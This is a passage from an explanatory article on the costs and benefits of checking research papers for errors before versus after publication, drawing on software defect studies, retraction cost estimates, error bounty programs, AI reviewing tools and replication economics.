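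Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged where each defect arose, where they removed it and how long they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so their figures include time spent looking for defects. A coding mistake took a median of 10 minutes to remove in code review and 16 minutes in acceptance testing, when users try the program. A mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for mistakes made during planning, from 8 minutes to 24.

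The times varied so widely that the study could easily have missed a moderate increase, so it is much stronger evidence against a fiftyfold rise than against a twofold one. The projects were also mostly small, and all the teams used the same disciplined method. Other studies do find increases. Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, lists one from 2016 that found a rise of up to 6.7 times and one from 2017 that found a rise of about 24 times.

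The data also stop before delivery, so they don't cover bugs that customers found. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had reported enormous increases well before delivery, which should have shown up in these data. There is little evidence about costs after delivery. Participants from Toshiba and IBM told a series of workshops that late fixes in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but gave no raw data.

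Before submission, a research paper is much like one of these small projects. An author who learns of the dropped year from a reviewer changes the same line of code as one who finds it in the first draft, then reruns the analysis and updates the figures. That takes longer than fixing the error in the first draft, but probably not fifty times longer, unless the author has built weeks of other work on the result, as Sutter had. Publication corresponds to the delivery of software, the stage for which the software evidence is weakest.

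### The cost of 100 errors

The price of each repair is only part of the cost. A fuller account is:

expected cost = (errors caught at each check × cost of fixing them there) + (errors never caught × harm each one does) + (false alarms × time to dismiss each one)

The first part is a sum over all the checks. Any fee for running a check comes on top.

These invented numbers illustrate how the formula works. A group of papers contains 100 errors. Peer review catches 30% of them, at 10 units each. Journals correct 10% of the rest after publication, at 200 units each, and every remaining error does 50 units of harm. The authors can add a check before submission that finds 60% of the errors, at 1 unit each. The table gives the cost in units, with the number of errors in brackets. In the middle column, reviewers are as likely to find an error the early check missed as one it caught. In the last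 column, reviewers can find only errors that the early check also finds, so they have nothing left to catch.

| | No early check | Early check, independent of reviewers | Early check, same errors as reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before submission | 0 | 60 (60) | 60 (60) |
| Fixed during review | 300 (30) | 120 (12) | 0 |
| Corrected after publication | 1,400 (7) | 560 (2.8) | 800 (4) |
| Never caught | 3,150 (63) | 1,260 (25.2) | 1,800 (36) |
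| Total | 4,850 | 2,000 | 2,660 |

The early check saves 2,850 units in the middle column and 2,190 in the last. If dismissing a false alarm takes half a unit, 5,700 false alarms, or 95 for every real error found, would cancel out the saving in the middle column.

Very little of this saving comes from easier repairs. In the middle column, fixing errors before publication takes 180 units instead of 300, a saving of 120. The other 2,730 units are saved because fewer errors reach print. Even if a repair before submission took 10 units, as much as one during review, the early check would still save 2,310. The case for early checking therefore depends less on the dispute between Boehm and Menzies than on how much harm a published error does, which is the hardest number to find.

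Errors vary enormously in importance, and the single average used in the example hides this. In the example, correcting a published error costs 200 units and leaving it alone does only 50 units of harm, so journals would save money by never correcting anything. That can't be right if they mostly correct the errors that matter. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who offers rewards for mistakes found in his own papers, pays more for the important ones. His *Bug Bounty Program* offers €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement, €50 for one that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion, and €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract. A check that finds 60% of errors but mostly the €10 kind would save far less than the table suggests.

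### What a retracted paper costs

The best-known real figure comes from Stern et al. (2014), *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*. Stern et al. looked at 291 papers, nearly all from the United States, that journals had retracted for misconduct. Of these, 149 had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They divided each grant by the number of papers it had produced and added up the shares for each retracted paper, which gave a mean of $392,582 and a median of $239,381. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, uses a similar method for ordinary NIH papers and gets about $300,000, so the retracted papers were not unusually expensive.

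These sums are what the research cost, and catching an error earlier would not always have saved them. If someone fabricates data, the grant money has been spent by the time there is a draft to check. If a trial has the wrong control group, only checking the plan before the trial began would have helped. With a coding error, however, the rainfall records are still good, and correcting the code recovers almost all the value of the work, whether that happens before publication or five years after. The harm from the delay comes from what other people did with the wrong answer in the meantime.

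Investigations add to the cost. Stern et al. cite one misconduct case that cost a cancer institute more than $500,000, and an analysis of 17 cases that put the cost of each between about $100,000 and $2 million. An honest mistake rarely needs such an inquiry, so these figures are of little use for estimating the cost of an ordinary correction.

The NIH spent about $58 million on the retracted papers over two decades, well under 1% of its budget. Ferric Fang, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Dollar Costs of Scientific Misconduct Smaller Than Feared* that the major harms were ones "you cannot put a dollar sign on", such as bad decisions, misdirected policy and time lost by scientists who try to build on false findings.

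The harm from catching an error late can be hard to measure. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt that influenced European austerity policy. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, they had selected only 15 of the 20 countries they meant to include in a key spreadsheet calculation, a mistake much like the dropped year. A doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, found it three years later while trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment. Counting the rows in 2010 would have taken almost no effort. But nobody can say how much harm the delay did, because governments had other reasons for austerity, and Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

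### What reviewers and code checkers cost

Human reviewers can spend hours for each major error they catch. Untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment spent just under two hours on a paper and averaged about 42 minutes per major error found, but each paper had nine. If a paper has only one, and a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it, journals use more than six hours of reviewing for each such error they catch. Reviewers are usually unpaid, but The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, pays $200 to $400 per evaluation, according to *For prospective evaluators*.

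Checking code takes longer. There seems to be no public figure for how long a journal's data editor spends on each article, but the one-day events that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues organised give an idea. The average team put about 20 hours of work into its article. Human-only teams spent 11 or 12 hours for each major error they found, although that time also included their other tasks.

The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays people to look for mistakes in published psychology papers, much as software companies offer bounties for finding security flaws. Nature reports that a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project has 250,000 francs (about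 $289,000) and planned to check 100 papers, an average of 2,500 francs each.

The first paper ERROR checked, by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, had only minor errors. Wessel reported them to the journal, and its editor decided that they did not warrant a correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. ERROR had therefore paid for a check that changed nothing in print. But Wessel's lab then began entering data twice and reviewing its code, which may prevent errors in later papers. The formula leaves out this benefit. Estimating the ratio of benefits to costs is one of the project's goals, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, and its funding runs until January 2028.

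### A 30-cent review and the hours after it

AI reviews cost almost nothing by comparison, and the price is still falling. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in policy evaluation papers. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. In July 2026, the best model, Codex 5.6 Sol, reached a 99% detection rate on papers with a single error, up from around 30% for the leading models eighteen months earlier.

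Someone still has to check the comments an AI reviewer produces. The best reviewer in Litvak's test cost 30 cents a paper and made about 51 comments on each. Nobody timed how long those comments take to check, but scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took nine and a half minutes on average to judge a criticism. At that rate, 51 comments would take about eight hours. Authors know their own papers and could dismiss many comments at a glance, but even at an average of five minutes each, they would need four and a quarter hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $210 of work, or about 700 times the price of the review.

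Whether the early check is worthwhile depends on how many errors each paper contains. Suppose the 100 errors in the worked example are spread over ten papers, as Litvak's were. The AI reviewer makes 510 comments, and 60 of them identify real errors. In the worst case, the other 450 are false alarms, and dismissing them takes 225 units, a small part of the 2,850 saved. If the same 100 errors are spread over 100 papers, the AI reviewer makes 5,100 comments. In the worst case, 5,040 of them are false alarms, which take 2,520 units to dismiss. The early check then saves a net 330 units if it finds different errors from the later reviewers. If it finds the same ones, the saving before false alarms is only 2,190 units, so the check loses a net 330.

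These sums count every comment that matched no planted error as worthless, which is too harsh. They also assume that a tool makes as many comments on a good paper as on a bad one. A tool that made five comments on each of the 100 papers and still found 60 errors would raise 440 false alarms instead of 5,040. Authors would now benefit far more from fewer comments than from a further fall in price.

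Biswas and colleagues produced AI reviews of nearly 23,000 conference papers for less than $23,000 in total, but reading the reviews could cost far more. If one person spent half an hour on each review, reading them all would take about 11,500 hours, or $575,000 at $50 an hour. Some survey respondents complained that the long reviews created extra work for authors and other reviewers, though 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and only 20% did not.

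Correct reports can be a burden too. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid the first reader to report each mistake in his books, traditionally $2.56. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026) reports that he has stopped examining new reports for now, because language models let readers send them faster than he can check them. Judging from a sample, he thinks most recent reports describe mistakes that other readers had already found. These reports are correct, but recognising each one as a repeat takes time. A journal that invited AI-assisted error reports on everything it had published could soon have the same problem.

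All these costs are small compared with the cost of research, which IFP estimates at $300,000 per NIH paper. The table shows how often each check would have to save $300,000 of research to pay for itself, assuming a rate of $50 an hour for the AI review and the code check.

| Check | Approximate cost per paper | Must save one paper's worth of research in |
|---|---|---|
| AI review, with sifting | $210 | 1 of 1,400 checks |
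| Paid expert evaluation | $400 | 1 of 750 |
| Code check by a small team | $1,000 | 1 of 300 |
| ERROR review | $2,900 | 1 of 100 |
| Full replication of a laboratory study | $75,000 | 1 of 4 |

The first three checks look easy to justify for biomedical research, even though most errors ruin only part of a paper. A theoretical paper that took one person three months costs much less to produce, so each check would have to succeed far more often to be worth doing.

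### Who pays and who benefits

The person who does the early checking rarely gets most of the benefit. In the worked example, suppose that authors make repairs before publication, journals and universities handle corrections, and readers bear the harm. The early check saves 2,850 units in total, but only 120 of those go to the authors. For their own benefit, authors should therefore drop the tool if it raises more than 240 false alarms, although the check is worthwhile overall until it raises 5,700. The ten-paper case has 450 false alarms, so an author who counted only their own time would refuse a check that was clearly worthwhile overall.

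Authors have other reasons to be careful, including pride and reputation. Penalties for misconduct are severe. Stern et al. found that researchers' output fell by a median of 92% after US authorities ruled against them. But an honest mistake may go unpunished even when someone finds it, as Wessel's did, and authors have little to gain from looking for one after publication. That may help explain why only 17 authors had agreed to an ERROR review by August 2024, although the project had selected 134 papers and offered to pay authors for taking part. Most of the others never replied, while some no longer had the data or cited legal obstacles.

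People who find errors are in a similar position. According to Nature, those with the skills to find errors are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who may damage their careers by casting doubt on a senior colleague's paper. Herndon checked Reinhart and Rogoff's work as a homework assignment, and his check was useful to many people.

Patients are furthest from the decision about checking and can lose the most. Stern et al. mention fraudulent studies of a fluid treatment, which led doctors to use a therapy with higher mortality than standard care. IFP describes the fraudulent DECREASE trials, which made a harmful pre-surgery routine look beneficial, influenced medical guidelines and may have led to tens of thousands of deaths. An author's own check would not have stopped these frauds, but an honest coding error in a trial could reach patients the same way, and they could not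 have asked for the code to be checked.

Funders are better placed to pay for checks, because errors waste their money and they can require a check as a condition of a grant. Malte Elson, who leads ERROR, told Nature that funders pay for an error twice, once for the research that turns out to be wrong and again by missing a better project they could have funded. At AAAI-26, however, OpenAI donated the computing, and authors and reviewers supplied the reading time.

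### When it is cheaper to wait

Checking early means checking every paper, including those nobody will use, whereas waiting shows which papers matter to readers. For a paper without readers, the early check in the example saves only 120 units, all of them for the authors, and 240 false alarms cancel out that saving.

Errors can also be harder to find early. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that claims about cheap early fixes leave out the cost of finding the mistakes. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try the software, and some faults appear only when the parts are combined. In research, a result may look suspicious only after a second group gets a different one.

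IFP has calculated when replicating a paper saves more than it costs. A typical biomedical paper collects about 50 citations in 15 years. Most are incidental, but IFP estimates that together they redirect research equivalent to about 1.8 papers, or $540,000. IFP puts the chance that such a paper is unreliable at 11%, so the expected waste is about $59,000. A replication costs about $75,000, so it would lose money even if it prevented all of that waste. It prevents only some, because a failed replication reduces later citations by about 35% and comes after some of the money has been wasted. IFP estimates that each dollar spent on replicating such a paper three years after publication saves 16 cents.

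For a paper that will get 600 citations and has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, each dollar spent on replication saves $7.77. IFP concludes that replication is worthwhile for between 5% and 10% of NIH-funded papers. The 11% figure is uncertain because it comes from reruns of social science papers. The calculation also counts only wasted research money, so a paper that affects how doctors treat patients could be worth replicating with far fewer citations.

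Funders can also wait too long to replicate a paper. By its sixth year, an average paper has received almost half of its eventual citations. IFP gives the example of a paper with 200 expected citations and a 20% chance of being wrong. Replicating it after three years returns $1.36 for each dollar spent, but after six years only 71 cents. Funders therefore have a few years to see that a paper is becoming influential and still prevent most of the waste.

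How long to wait before checking papers depends partly on the price of the check. Replicating 1,000 papers at $75,000 each would cost $75 million, while replicating only the 50 most influential would cost $3.75 million. The difference is smaller between giving all 1,000 papers an AI review with sifting, at about $210,000, and giving the top 50 an ERROR-style review, at $145,000. A program that counts rows or looks up references costs so little that there is hardly any reason to wait, as long as it raises few false alarms.
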